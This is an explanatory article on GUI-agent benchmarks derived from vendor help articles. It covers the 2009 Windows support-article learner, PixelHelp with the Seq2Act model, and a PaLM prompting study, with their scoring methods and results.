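# Benchmarks for GUI agents built from vendor help documentation

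## Help articles, recorded screens and GUI agents

A GUI agent is a program that operates software through its graphical user interface (the windows, menus and buttons on a screen), by tapping, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. A help article is a page on which a software vendor explains, usually in numbered steps, how to do something in its product, such as turn on Wi-Fi or block a caller. Since 2009, several research groups have turned steps from help articles into tasks and measured how many of them an agent can carry out. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them.

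Help articles are attractive sources for benchmarks because the vendor has already written down both a task and its solution. However, vendors write for people, who fill gaps in instructions without noticing, and a scoring program cannot fill those gaps.

### What a GUI agent does

An agent works in a cycle. It observes the current screen, chooses an action and executes it. The screen changes, and the cycle starts again, until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, put the middle part of the cycle into one line:

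a_t ~ π(g, o_t, m_t)

Here g is the user's goal, o_t is what the agent observes at step t, and m_t is what it has kept from earlier steps. The policy π, now usually a large model trained on text and images, uses these to choose the next action a_t. The agent can choose only from its action set, the actions the benchmark's designers allow. If the set doesn't include scrolling, the agent can't reach any setting below the bottom edge of the screen.

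Agents differ more in what they observe than in what they do. An agent can be given a screenshot, which every platform can supply, but it then has to work out from the pixels which areas are buttons. The alternatives are text descriptions of the interface that the software maintains.

On Android, this description is the view hierarchy, a tree of everything on the screen. According to Android Developers' *Layouts in views*, visible items such as buttons and lines of text sit inside invisible containers that determine the layout. Each item, or UI element, has a type and a position, and often text and an identifier. On a Wi-Fi settings screen, one container might hold the label "Wi-Fi" and a switch next to it.

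A browser holds all of a web page's elements, attributes and text in a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM). From the DOM it builds another tree, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar aids. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, this tree gives each element a name, a description, a role (such as "button") and a state (such as "checked"). Phones and desktop systems have accessibility trees too.

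None of these trees is fully dependable. According to Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo*, an Android accessibility tree may not match the view hierarchy one-to-one, because a custom element can report a tree of its own. Bai and colleagues add that such trees are often incomplete or don't match what the screen displays. They can also be very large. The survey cites web pages whose raw DOM runs to 800,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Partly for these reasons, and in line with a wider trend among agents, *OS-Omni* (2026), a recent benchmark across several platforms, uses only screenshots in its main experiments. Benchmark builders have to consider this when they record, because an agent that works from pixels can't use a recording that holds only the view hierarchy.

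### One article in three forms

A short example will serve throughout. Li, He and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, took it from Google's help pages for its Pixel phones when they built the benchmark PixelHelp:

1. Open your device's Settings app.
2. Tap Network & internet.
3. Click Wi-Fi.
4. Turn on Wi-Fi.

A person needs nothing more. A program needs the steps in a fixed form, and turning the written steps into a structured list of actions is known as parsing. Li and colleagues break each action into an operation (tap), an object (the thing to tap) and, where the operation needs one, an argument, such as the text to type. Venkatesh, Talukdar and Narayanan (2022), in *UGIF*, use short commands for the same purpose. In their notation the Wi-Fi article becomes:

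```
tap("Settings")
tap("Network & internet")
tap("Wi-Fi")
toggle("Wi-Fi", True)
```

In this example, the parser maps "Open", "Tap" and "Click" to the same command. It maps "Turn on" to a separate toggle command, because "Wi-Fi" on the last screen is only a label and the control is the switch beside it. To carry out a toggle command, the system of Venkatesh and colleagues finds the label and taps the nearest switch in the view hierarchy.

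The list still names UI elements without giving their locations on the screen. Grounding means finding the element on the current screen that a described action refers to. It depends on the screen as much as on the words. For example, "Wi-Fi" refers to a row in a menu at step 3 and a switch at step 4.

The third form is a demonstration, a recording of someone carrying out the task, stored as a sequence of screens and actions. Li and colleagues had people follow each instruction on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer, while a logger stored every touch, the element touched and the view hierarchy. Venkatesh and colleagues saved a screenshot as well, and they saved it just before each action took effect, so that every screen in the record is paired with the decision someone made on it. For the Wi-Fi article such a recording would come to this:

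| Step | Screen before the action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen with app icons | Tap the "Settings" icon |
| 2 | Main list of settings | Tap the row "Network & internet" |
| 3 | Network settings | Tap the row "Wi-Fi" |
| 4 | Wi-Fi settings, with the switch off | Tap the switch beside "Wi-Fi" |

The files of Venkatesh and colleagues record the action as the index of an element in the screen's list, which stores each element's text, type and position.

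Replay means executing a recorded or extracted action sequence again on a device, an emulator or a virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer). The Android testing library described in Android Developers' *class UiDevice* includes a function for recording that writes the layout of every window to a file, and one for replay that clicks at given coordinates. Even a faithful replay is reliable only from the starting state in which the demonstration was recorded. For example, tapping a switch reverses it, so on a phone where Wi-Fi is already on, the four recorded taps turn it off.

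Researchers can also give an agent the same task in two ways. A step-by-step instruction lists each action, as the help article does, while a goal-only instruction, such as "Turn on Wi-Fi", gives only the intended result. An agent that succeeds with the steps has shown that it can read instructions and locate things on a screen. Without them, it also needs some knowledge of the software or the ability to explore it.

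### Why vendor articles attract benchmark builders

Benchmark tasks that researchers invent may have little to do with what people want from their software. In *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize instructions written by hand or by language models for this reason, and draw instead on in-app help, websites and search logs. Help articles plausibly reflect real demand because, as Venkatesh and colleagues point out, developers often write their lists of frequently asked questions with common tasks in mind.

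Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Action Models*, consider application documentation highly reliable because product teams maintain it, but still had to filter out outdated pages. The documentation is also easy to gather because it is public. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DocOS*, collected and cleaned official documentation with an automated script.

These advantages are a bit weaker than they look. Formal documentation leaves out some of what users need, so Wang and colleagues added a sample of queries from the search engine Bing. Models may also have been trained on public text, in which case a good score could partly reflect memory. For this reason, Cao, Lei and colleagues (2024), who built the *Spider2-V* tasks from official software tutorials, had annotators change at least two things in each tutorial.

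### Gaps, personal data and outdated steps

Three problems come up again and again when researchers turn articles into tasks.

Some steps in help articles leave out actions that readers can work out for themselves. "Open your device's Settings app" takes a single tap only if the Settings icon is on the screen. Otherwise, a person has to look for it, but hardly notices the extra step. Writers also put several actions into one step. For example, the second step in the current version of Google's *Connect to Wi-Fi networks on your Pixel phone* has two taps. In *Grounding Open-Domain Instructions to Automate Web Support Tasks*, Xu, Masling and colleagues (2021) had someone walk through each task, add the missing steps and split those that combined several actions. An agent can follow the edited instructions, but it gets help that the vendor's own readers do not.

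Other steps need the user's own data. After switching Wi-Fi on, readers of Google's page must tap a listed network and, if necessary, enter its password. The article cannot specify the user's network or password, so a benchmark builder must drop the step, have the agent ask, or invent the details. Li and colleagues dropped instructions such as "Tap the app you want to uninstall". Xu and colleagues gave their agent an action for asking the user. Wang and colleagues had tasks like "highlight text in document", which specifies neither the text nor the document, so they prepared sample documents and had a language model fill in the details.

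Finally, help articles become outdated as the software changes. In the 2020 version of the example, the tap after "Network & internet" was "Wi-Fi". By December 2025, Google's page used "Internet" for that step almost throughout, but a subsection on changing a saved network still used "Wi-Fi", apparently left over from an older version of Android. A person who can't find "Wi-Fi" will probably try "Internet", but a program that searches the screen for matching text may find nothing or select the wrong element. If a benchmark combines old text with new software, the agent loses points for the vendor's mistake. Keeping the old software with the old text leaves the task solvable, but makes it less and less representative of the phones people own.

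### Scoring against a recording and running live

Once the tasks exist, there are two broad ways to test an agent on them.

One method needs no device. The evaluator shows the agent a stored screen, asks for the next action, compares the answer with the recorded action and moves on to the next stored screen. The usual strict score is exact match, which counts a task as solved only if every predicted action equals the recorded one. Li and colleagues call this Complete Match and also report Partial Match, the share of recorded steps that the agent got right. An agent that predicts the first three Wi-Fi actions correctly and misses the switch scores 0 on Complete Match and 0.75 on Partial Match. Longer tasks are harder to match exactly. If an agent has a 90% chance of matching each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 66% chance of matching all four steps of the Wi-Fi task, but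 only a 43% chance of matching all the steps of an eight-step task.

Stored recordings are easy to produce and reuse, and every agent faces identical screens, but each recording contains only one route. Google's page mentions another way to reach the Wi-Fi settings, which is to swipe down from the top of the screen and tap the Wi-Fi icon. An agent that did so would fail exact match on its first action. For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every acceptable action at each step of 508 mobile tasks and found 2.95 on average. Accepting only the recorded action could lower an agent's score by as much as 16 percentage points. Venkatesh and colleagues knew that their tasks allowed several routes but used exact match because they wanted the agent to follow the article exactly. That reasoning is fair for step-by-step instructions but doesn't apply to goal-only instructions,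 which don't tell the agent which route to take.

The other way is to run the agent live, on a device, an emulator or a virtual machine. A wrong tap then leads to a wrong screen, and the agent can notice and go back, which is impossible with a recording. A live run also permits a final-state check, which scores the run by the state of the device or its files afterward and ignores the path. For the Wi-Fi task, both routes pass because the check only tests whether Wi-Fi is on.

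An agent that does nothing will pass a check that Wi-Fi is on if it was already on at the start. Builders of live benchmarks therefore have to control the starting state as well as the check, and Cao and colleagues begin every run from a stored snapshot of a virtual machine. Someone also has to write the check for each task, which often takes close knowledge of how the application works inside. In the earliest project here, *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (2009), Branavan, Chen and colleagues considered verifying task completion but settled for a rougher signal, calling verification "a challenging system issue in its own right".

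Live applications also change between runs. Im and colleagues list advertisements, pop-ups and updates among the causes, and observe that most live benchmarks therefore use only a few open-source or tightly controlled apps. This makes it harder to build live benchmarks from help articles, since many of them describe commercial products that vendors keep updating.

### The seven cases

The projects that follow each found their own way through these choices:

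- Windows help articles (2009): Branavan and colleagues had a program carry out Microsoft's support articles in Windows 2000.
- PixelHelp (2020): Li and colleagues recorded tasks from Google's Pixel phone help.
- RUSS (2021): Xu and colleagues used the help centres of popular websites.
- UGIF (2022): Venkatesh and colleagues returned to Google's support pages, with phone screens in eight languages.
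- Microsoft's pipeline (2024 and 2025): Wang and colleagues, and then Mu and colleagues, automated the path from Office help to recorded runs.
- Spider2-V (2024): Cao and colleagues turned official tutorials for professional data software into live tasks.
- DocOS (2026): Liu and colleagues require the agent to find the right help page before using it.

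## Windows help articles carried out in a virtual machine (2009)

In 2009, researchers usually used supervised learning to teach programs to follow instructions. People wrote out the correct actions for each training document, and a model learned to reproduce them. Branavan and colleagues wanted to avoid most of that labour, so they gave their program Microsoft's support articles and a working copy of Windows, let it try actions, and used separate code to evaluate each attempt. Their paper won a best-paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, according to MIT News' *Computer learns language by playing games*.

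At IBM, Lau, Drews and Nichols compared three ways of turning written instructions into commands on web pages in *Interpreting Written How-To Instructions* (2009). They paid volunteers 25 cents for each set of instructions, while Branavan and colleagues used text that a vendor had published for its customers.

### The articles and the machine

The team collected 128 articles from support.microsoft.com on performing tasks and fixing problems in Windows, and used 70 for training, 18 for choosing settings and 40 for the final test. The articles average only 4.4 sentences but call for 10.4 actions, or more than two per sentence. The paper opens with a guide to removing a leftover temporary folder. In Microsoft's article on the same problem, *Msdownld.tmp Folder Remains on the Computer After You Install Internet Explorer*, the first step is "Click Start, point to Search, and then click For Files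 or Folders". The wording also varies widely, with at least six ways of telling the reader to click Internet Options on the Tools menu.

The program worked in Windows 2000 on a virtual machine. A small agent inside Windows used the Win32 API, the Windows programming interface, to list the visible objects with their labels, locations and parent windows. The learner received this text and position data, not pixels. It could send four commands: left-click, right-click, double-click and type-into, which included the text to type. It had no command for hovering or scrolling, so "Point to Settings" had to become a left-click.

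The team chose Windows 2000 because it was easy to instrument and help documents were available, according to the project page for a 2010 sequel, *Reading Between the Lines* by Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay. The agent handled only objects from the standard Windows 2000 interface library, so it couldn't operate an application's custom controls. The virtual machine had no connection to the outside world, which ruled out any step that needed a download.

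Trial and error was slow in this setup. Restoring the machine to its saved starting state took about 30 seconds and each command about one second, so one attempt at an average article took around 40 seconds. But Windows responded the same way to the same commands, so the team could store each response and reuse it when the learner repeated itself. In total, the learner encountered 13,088 different states.

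### Choosing a command

The system has to decide which words to act on as well as what to click. It keeps track of both in what Branavan and colleagues call a mapping state:

s = (E, d, j, W)

E is the set of objects now on the screen, d is the article, j is the number of the sentence the system is working on, and W is the set of words in that sentence that it has already used. An action also has several parts:

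a = (c, R, W′)

Here c is the command, R holds its parameters (the object to click and any text to type), and W′ is the run of unused words that the command is supposed to carry out. The system can assign words that describe no action to a null command. Since W′ can come from anywhere in the unused part of the sentence, the system can handle "click Services after expanding the list", where the word order differs from the click order.

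At each step the system lists the possible actions, about 27 on average, and gives each a probability:

p(a | s; θ) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(θ · φ(s, a′))

The function φ describes an action in a given state by 4,438 numbers, called features. Most are yes-or-no values, such as whether the object is in the foreground, or whether the word "click" is paired with the command left-click. One measures how closely a word resembles an object's label by counting the single-character edits that separate them. The vector θ holds a weight for each feature. An action's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, and the formula turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For example, two possible actions with scores of 2 and 1 would have probabilities of 73% and 27%. The model is called log-linear because the logarithm of an action's probability is a linear function of its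 features, apart from a constant shared by every action in that state.

Training consists of finding good weights. They start as small random numbers, so the first attempts are close to guesswork. For each article, the system draws actions at random according to their current probabilities, executes them in Windows, and receives a reward r(h) for the whole run h. It then changes the weights by a policy-gradient update, which makes the actions of a well-rewarded run more probable:

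θ ← θ + r(h) · Σ_t [φ(s_t, a_t) − Σ_a′ p(a′ | s_t; θ) φ(s_t, a′)]

The bracket is the difference between the features of the action taken at step t and their average over all the actions available there. Suppose that in the two-action example the system takes the more likely action, and only that action has a certain feature. The feature's value is 1 and its average is 0.73, so the difference is 0.27. A reward of 0.8 raises the feature's weight by about 0.2, while a reward of −1 lowers it by 0.27.

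A single reward multiplies the terms for every action in the run, so one bad click also counts against the good clicks before it. To get more out of each run, the team repeated the update for the portion starting at the second action, the portion starting at the third, and so on, using the reward each portion had earned. In the final test, the system always takes the most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

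### A reward from the words on the screen

The method depends on its reward, which Branavan and colleagues based on detecting dead ends because verifying completed tasks in Windows was too hard. If a reader has followed the instructions correctly so far, the next sentence should mention something now on the screen, so when none of its words resembles any label there, an earlier step probably went wrong. The later Spider2-V benchmark does verify completed tasks, using a final-state check for each one.

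Branavan's doctoral thesis, *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications* (2012), writes the reward out as a formula. For an article with sentences u_1 to u_ℓ:

r(h) = Σ_{i=1}^{ℓ−1} r_d(u_i, u_{i+1})

r_d(u_i, u_{i+1}) = (|W| / |u_i|) · (1 − n_c / |u_i|) if a word in u_{i+1} matches a label on the screen, and −1 if none does

|u_i| is the number of words in the sentence, |W| is how many of them the system assigned to commands, and n_c is the number of commands it executed. The first factor favours using all the words, and the second discourages unnecessary clicks.

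One example in the thesis is an article about the remote registry service, a background program in Windows. Its first sentence is "Right click 'My Computer' on the desktop, and click the Manage menu option." The second is an instruction to click "Services" after expanding "Services and Applications".

- **Correct click.** The system right-clicks "My Computer" and left-clicks "Manage". A window opens with an entry called "Services and Applications", which matches the second sentence. The system has used 12 of the first sentence's 13 words (all but "and") on two commands, so the reward for that sentence is 12/13 × (1 − 2/13), or about 0.78.
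- **Wrong click.** The system right-clicks "My Computer" but then chooses "Properties" from the same menu. Suppose the dialog that opens has no label resembling "Services" or "Applications". Nothing matches the second sentence, and the reward is −1.

No person has to label the correct clicks, but a mistake can easily go undetected. The third sentence of the same article is an instruction to set the service to start automatically, and the Windows taskbar has a button labelled "Start". As long as the taskbar is visible, the word "start" will match, even if the system carried out the second sentence incorrectly. Branavan and colleagues acknowledge that such false matches occur.

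Errors in the last sentence also go undetected, because the sum in the formula stops one sentence earlier. The system could set the service to "Disabled" instead of "Automatic" without penalty. This gap matters because the last sentence of a help article is often the one that changes the setting. Labels also don't show the state of a control. The guide to removing the temporary folder includes a step to clear a checkbox, but the checkbox's label is the same whether or not it is ticked.

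The check can also penalize correct work because it relies on every sentence naming something on the screen, which warnings and background information may not do. How often this happens depends on the writer. When Lau and colleagues divided their volunteers' instructions into segments, 146 of the 274 segments in their training set contained no command. This kind of reward would probably work much less well on such text than on Microsoft's terse articles.

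Still, the reward only has to be right more often than not, and it has the advantage of arriving after nearly every sentence. Developers of GUI agents continue to use policy gradients, but they typically reward only the completed task. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs now commonly last 50 to 200 steps, and that a single verdict at the end doesn't show which step was at fault.

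### How many articles it got right

For the test, Branavan and colleagues wrote out the correct actions for each article by hand and compared the system's actions with them, rather than relying on the reward. An action counts as correct if the command and its parameters match, a sentence if all its actions are correct, and a document if all its sentences are. The document score therefore requires an exact match, even though the system was running live and its mistakes affected later steps.

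The experiments compared two simple baselines with three versions of the full model. Both baselines scan each sentence from left to right and act on the first object mentioned, one with a random command and the other always with a left-click. One version of the model learns from the label-overlap reward alone, another from hand-written solutions for 20 of the 70 training articles and the reward for the other 50, and the third from hand-written solutions for all 70.

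| Version | Actions correct | Sentences correct | Documents correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random command | 12.8% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Always left-click | 28.7% | 19.7% | 10.0% |
| Label-overlap reward only | 64.7% | 59.0% | 37.5% |
| Reward plus 20 solved articles | 72.3% | 70.2% | 47.5% |
| All 70 articles solved by hand | 75.6% | 71.4% | 52.5% |

The paper emphasises that training with the reward alone came within 11 percentage points of full supervision, but that figure is for single actions. For whole documents, which are what a user would care about, the gap is 15 points. With only 40 test articles, that is a difference of six articles (15 against 21), and neither of the two increases between reward alone and full supervision is statistically significant. The advantage over the baselines is much more secure, since always left-clicking completes only four articles.

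The document scores look surprisingly high beside the action scores because errors cluster. One wrong click usually leads to a screen where the remaining steps are impossible, so an article tends to go entirely right or fail from some point onward. If errors were independent, a system with 64.7% action accuracy would complete a ten-action article about 1% of the time. Short articles also raise the document scores, since they require only a few correct actions.

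In the documents it completed, the system matched 99.1% of words to the right actions when trained with full supervision, and 81.9% when trained with the reward alone. So the reward sometimes led the system to the correct click after matching the wrong words to it, as one would expect, since the reward doesn't depend on why an action was chosen.

### Instructions that leave steps out

The 2009 system could execute a command only if some words in the article described it. It failed on "open control panel" because this takes three clicks in Windows 2000 (Start, Settings, Control Panel) and the text names only the last. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay let the system issue commands that no words in the article described. To keep the number of possibilities manageable, the system recorded every change of screen it caused during training, which gave it a partial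 map of Windows. When it evaluated a click, it could then look up the best reward it could expect along a known path from the resulting screen, the length of that path, and the average reward of earlier runs that had reached the same screen. For example, if clicking Start and then Settings had once revealed the Control Panel icon, that counted in favour of clicking Start.

On 60 new test articles, the 2010 system carried out 61.5% of these incomplete instructions correctly, against 2.2% for the 2009 system. The score depended on which places the map covered. Branavan reports 28.0% with a map of the same size that the team built by random clicking. Hand-written solutions reduced the score to 49.2%, because a learner that copies correct sequences explores less and ends up with a poorer map. The system carried out only 28.3% of complete articles correctly, because the incomplete instructions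 often come near the beginning, where an error makes the later steps fail.

The map also raised action accuracy on the original 40 articles from 64.7% to 79.3%. The 80% that MIT News quotes alongside its account of the 2009 award presumably comes from this result.

Exact match is a poor way to score goal-only instructions such as "open control panel". The system's own output includes two ways to open it, through the Start menu and through My Computer, and a run that took the route the annotator had not written down would count as a failure.

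## PixelHelp: 187 tasks from Google's phone support pages

Branavan and colleagues needed a running copy of Windows because their system learned by trying commands. In 2020, Li and colleagues at Google Research trained a model for phones without trial and error. They used one dataset to teach it to read instructions and another to teach it to find things on screens. They then tested it on PixelHelp, a set of 187 recorded tasks from Google's own help articles.

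### Collecting the tasks

The Pixel Phone Help pages explain common tasks on Google's phones, and a single page can cover several of them. Li and colleagues extracted the instructions from these pages and kept those that a program could execute from start to finish. They dropped instructions that leave a choice to the user. They also dropped those that involve a physical button, such as "Press the Power button for a few seconds", because an emulator can't carry them out. They don't report how many instructions they dropped, so we can't tell from PixelHelp what share of Google's help pages an agent could handle.

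Annotators then carried out the remaining tasks on a Pixel emulator, which logged their touches and the view hierarchy of each screen. Of the 187 tasks, 88 are general (such as configuring accounts), 38 involve Gmail, 31 involve Chrome and 30 involve Google Photos. The tasks take two to eight steps, with a median of four.

PixelHelp's tasks are simpler than the problems a phone owner would have. Venkatesh and colleagues, who later built a successor, point out that each element is assumed to be already visible on the screen, so an agent never has to scroll down to find a setting the article mentions.

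The dataset is small because recording was laborious. Apps look and behave differently from version to version, and someone has to install and configure them for each task. Li and colleagues reserved all of PixelHelp for testing because it was their only dataset that combined naturally written instructions with recorded actions. This made the test harder and more informative, since the model couldn't learn Google's layouts and phrasing from some PixelHelp tasks and apply them to others.

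### Training data without demonstrations

Li and colleagues avoided recording thousands of training tasks by splitting the problem between two models that could be trained on separate data. The first picks out the actions in a text, which doesn't require seeing a screen. The second finds an element on a screen, given only a short command rather than a whole article.

For reading, the team crawled the web for answers to questions such as how to change the input method on Android, and filtered the results with simple rules and by hand. Twenty-one contractors then marked the words for each action's operation ("tap"), its object ("Network & internet") and any text to type. The dataset, AndroidHowTo, covers 9,893 different instructions, with a median length of five steps and 59 tokens.

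Three annotators labelled each instruction. All three agreed on the full labelling for only 31% of instructions, and at least two agreed for 84%. For individual phrases, agreement among all three was 83.6% for operations, 72.07% for objects and 83.43% for text to type. Most disagreements were small, such as whether to mark "your Gmail address" or just "Gmail address", but an extra "your" still counts as an error under strict scoring.

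The team's test set for this part has about 900 instructions and includes only those on which the annotators agreed completely. This makes the right answers clear but leaves out the wording that people found hardest to label, so scores on it are probably somewhat inflated.

AndroidHowTo also has very few examples of typing. It contains about 190,000 operation phrases and 172,000 object phrases, but only 321 phrases of text to enter. PixelHelp is unlikely to expose this weakness because it excludes instructions that need the user's input.

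For finding elements, Li and colleagues generated commands automatically. They started from Rico, a public collection of 72,000 screens from 9,700 Android apps, with a screenshot and a view hierarchy for each screen. Annotators checked whether the element outlines in the hierarchy matched the screenshot, and the team discarded the screens that failed, leaving 25,677, a little over a third.

A program then picked elements at random on each screen and filled in templates to produce commands. It varied the verb (tap, click or press) and could refer to an element in several ways:

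- by name or type, as in "the OK button";
- by its place on the screen, as in "the menu at the top right corner";
- by its place relative to another element, as in "the icon to the right of Send".

The resulting dataset, RicoSCA, has 295,476 commands for 177,962 different elements. Nobody had to label the commands, because the program itself had picked each element and placed each phrase. Each command covers a single action, so during training the team joined several together to imitate longer instructions.

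### From sentence to tap

The model, which later papers call Seq2Act, first extracts the phrases that describe each action and then grounds them on the screen. Li and colleagues write an action as:

a_j = [r_j, o_j, u_j]

Here r_j is the operation at step j, o_j is the UI element and u_j is the argument, if there is one. A hat marks the article's phrase for each part. In the last step of the Wi-Fi article, "Turn on Wi-Fi", r̂ is "Turn on", ô is "Wi-Fi" and û is empty. The correct action is to click the switch.

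The probability of a whole sequence of m actions is then a product over its steps:

p(a_1, …, a_m | t, S) ≈ Π_j p(â_j | â_1, …, â_{j−1}, t) · p(a_j | â_j, s_j)

The symbol t stands for the article's words, and S for the series of screens s_1 to s_m. The first factor is the extraction model's probability for the phrases at step j, given the article and the phrases it has already extracted. The second is the grounding model's probability for the action, given those phrases and the current screen. If the correct phrases have a probability of 0.95 and the correct action has a probability of 0.9 at every step, each step contributes a factor of about 0.86, and the product for a four-step task is about 0.53.

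The formula is approximate because the model uses only the most likely interpretation of the article instead of weighing every possible one. This saves a great deal of computation, but the grounding model can't correct the extraction model's errors.

**Extraction.** The extraction model has to choose runs of words from the article, and an instruction of 59 tokens contains 1,770 possible runs. It uses a Transformer, a type of neural network that represents each item in a sequence by a vector (a list of numbers) computed from the item and everything around it. If h_k is the vector for token k, the model represents the run from token b to token d by their sum, and compares it with a query vector q_j for the phrase it needs:

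h_b:d = h_b + … + h_d

p(b, d) = exp(q_j · h_b:d) / Σ_b′,d′ exp(q_j · h_b′:d′)

As in the 2009 model, the exponentials turn scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Choosing whole runs of words allows one word to be used for two actions, like "click" in "click X and Y". A common alternative, which labels each word as the beginning, inside or outside of a phrase, can't easily represent such overlaps.

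Some object names also look like instructions. *HelpViz* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an article that ends with "Click Don't show notifications at all". Everything after "Click" is the name of an option, so a model that took "show" for another operation would add a step that doesn't exist.

**Grounding.** The second model separates the choice of operation from the choice of element:

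p(a_j | â_j, s_j) = p(r_j | r̂_j) · p(o_j | ô_j, s_j)

The operations are CLICK, TEXT, SWIPE and a signal that the sequence has ended. For TEXT, the model copies the words to type directly from the article. The operation depends only on the article's words and not on the screen, so the model cannot skip the click for "Turn on Wi-Fi" when Wi-Fi is already on.

The model's choice of element depends on the screen. Another Transformer computes a vector for each element from its name, type, coordinates, place in the view hierarchy and the elements around it. The model compares these vectors with one for the object phrase and picks the closest match. The surrounding elements help the model find the target of a phrase like "the icon to the right of Send", or a switch whose only name is on the label beside it.

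### Complete Match and Partial Match

For Complete Match, the predicted sequence must have the same length as the recorded one, and the same operation, element and argument at every step. Partial Match is the number of matching steps divided by the number of recorded steps. Li and colleagues report the average of each score over all the tasks. Take an invented prediction for the Wi-Fi task, with one wrong click in the middle and an unnecessary one at the end:

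| Step | Recorded action | Predicted action | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLICK the "Settings" icon | CLICK the "Settings" icon | Yes |
| 2 | CLICK "Network & internet" | CLICK "Network & internet" | Yes |
| 3 | CLICK "Wi-Fi" | CLICK "Mobile network" | No |
| 4 | CLICK the Wi-Fi switch | CLICK the Wi-Fi switch | Yes |
| 5 | None | CLICK the Wi-Fi switch | No |

Complete Match is 0 and Partial Match is 3/4, or 0.75. On a real phone the fifth click would turn Wi-Fi off again, but it doesn't change Partial Match because the denominator counts only recorded steps.

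The prediction also gets credit for step 4 that it wouldn't get on a phone. Tapping "Mobile network" would open a screen without the Wi-Fi switch, but in the test the model receives the recorded Wi-Fi screen next despite its mistake. Partial Match is therefore better read as accuracy on individual decisions than as the share of a task an agent would complete.

The definition leaves open how to align the two sequences when an extra action comes early. If the scorer compares steps by position, an unnecessary first click shifts all the later actions out of place and can reduce Partial Match to 0.

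### How well the model did

On AndroidHowTo's test set, the extraction model found every phrase correctly in 85.56% of instructions. It did almost as well with two other ways of representing runs of words, at 84.56% and 84.33%.

The full test on PixelHelp compared four ways of grounding the extracted phrases. The simplest picks the element whose name shares the most words with the phrase. Two others use graph networks, one that considers each element alone and one that also considers nearby elements in the view hierarchy. The fourth is the Transformer. The number of completed tasks can be calculated from the percentages.

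| Grounding method | Partial Match | Complete Match | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with element names | 62.44% | 42.25% | 79 of 187 |
| Graph network, each element alone | 76.44% | 52.41% | 98 of 187 |
| Graph network, with nearby elements | 82.50% | 59.36% | 111 of 187 |
| Transformer | 89.21% | 70.59% | 132 of 187 |

The Transformer's advantage is large, and Li and colleagues found it statistically significant over five runs. They suspect that distance in the view hierarchy doesn't reliably show which elements belong together, because developers can build the same screen with different trees. The Transformer also receives the tree positions, but it can learn how much weight to give them.

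After the extraction model has run, word overlap between the article and the names on the screen is enough to complete 79 of the 187 tasks. Google's writers usually call a menu item by its exact label, which is good practice in a help article but makes grounding easier. A user's request for "the internet stuff" would be much harder to match to a menu item.

The method also completed far more tasks (79, or 42%) than its step accuracy would suggest. If its errors were independent, getting 62.44% of steps right would let it complete only about 15% of four-step tasks. So the tasks seem to divide into those whose articles use the on-screen names throughout and those with at least one step that word matching can't handle, such as one involving a switch without its own name.

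With the Transformer, 55 tasks still failed. The extraction model made mistakes in 14 of the 187 tasks, adding extra steps in 11 and getting steps wrong in the other three, but it never skipped a step. At least 41 of the failures must therefore have come from grounding, the weaker half of the system.

Extraction was correct for 173 of PixelHelp's 187 articles (93%), a higher rate than on AndroidHowTo's test set. The writing probably explains the difference, since Li and colleagues describe PixelHelp's instructions as concise and consistent in style, while AndroidHowTo's vary in style and include more explanation around each step.

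The team also tried to reduce the effect of extraction errors. Instead of the extracted phrase, they gave the grounding model the extraction model's internal state at that step, which draws on the whole article and so might still be useful when the phrase was badly chosen. This worked "stunningly well" on RicoSCA commands held back from training but poorly on PixelHelp, probably because the internal state had picked up patterns in RicoSCA's templates that Google's articles don't share. Tests on synthetic commands alone would have favored the worse design.

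RicoSCA also influenced how the model represents words for location. Li and colleagues compared the learned vectors for these words with those for screen positions. "Top" corresponded closely to the top of the screen, but "bottom" corresponded to an area somewhat above the lower edge. Android often reserves the lowest strip for system buttons and the keyboard, which the dataset doesn't cover.

### A prompted language model in 2022

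Seq2Act needed hundreds of thousands of training examples. In 2022, a team that included Yang Li, the first author of the PixelHelp paper, tested how well a general language model could do with one or two. Their study, *Enabling Conversational Interaction with Mobile UI using Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and Li, 2023), used PaLM, a Google model that accepted at most 1,920 tokens of input.

PaLM could read only text, so the team converted each view hierarchy into simplified HTML. They chose HTML because PaLM had seen plenty of it in training. The conversion kept only visible elements at the ends of the tree's branches, numbered them, and included each one's text and any description from the app's developers. PaLM then received a screen and an instruction, and had to answer with the number of the right element.

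This was a narrower task than Seq2Act's. The published sample prompt contains a single step, "Open your device's Clock app", so PaLM apparently didn't have to divide an article into actions. It also didn't have to choose an operation, since the team scored only the sequence of elements.

| Examples in the prompt | Partial Match | Complete Match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29% | 0% |
| One, from another app | 74.69% | 31.67% |
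| Two, from other apps | 75.28% | 34.44% |
| One, from the same app | 78.35% | 40.00% |
| Two, at least one from the same app | 80.36% | 45.00% |
| Seq2Act, for comparison | 89.21% | 70.59% |

The first of the two examples produced nearly all of the improvement, perhaps because it showed PaLM what form the answer should take. Wang, Li and Li call the performance competitive for a model that had seen only two examples, which is fair for individual steps but generous for whole tasks. The best version of PaLM got 80% of steps right, against 62% for the 2020 word-overlap method, but its Complete Match score was less than three points higher.

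This is because PaLM's mistakes were scattered across many tasks, and under Complete Match a single mistake fails the whole task. If errors occurred independently at a rate of about 20% per step, around 42% of four-step tasks would have no errors, which is close to the 45% that PaLM achieved. The test set also seems to have been slightly smaller than 187 tasks, since the percentages fit 180 tasks but not 187. The team had taken some screens from PixelHelp to use as examples, and presumably left the affected tasks out.

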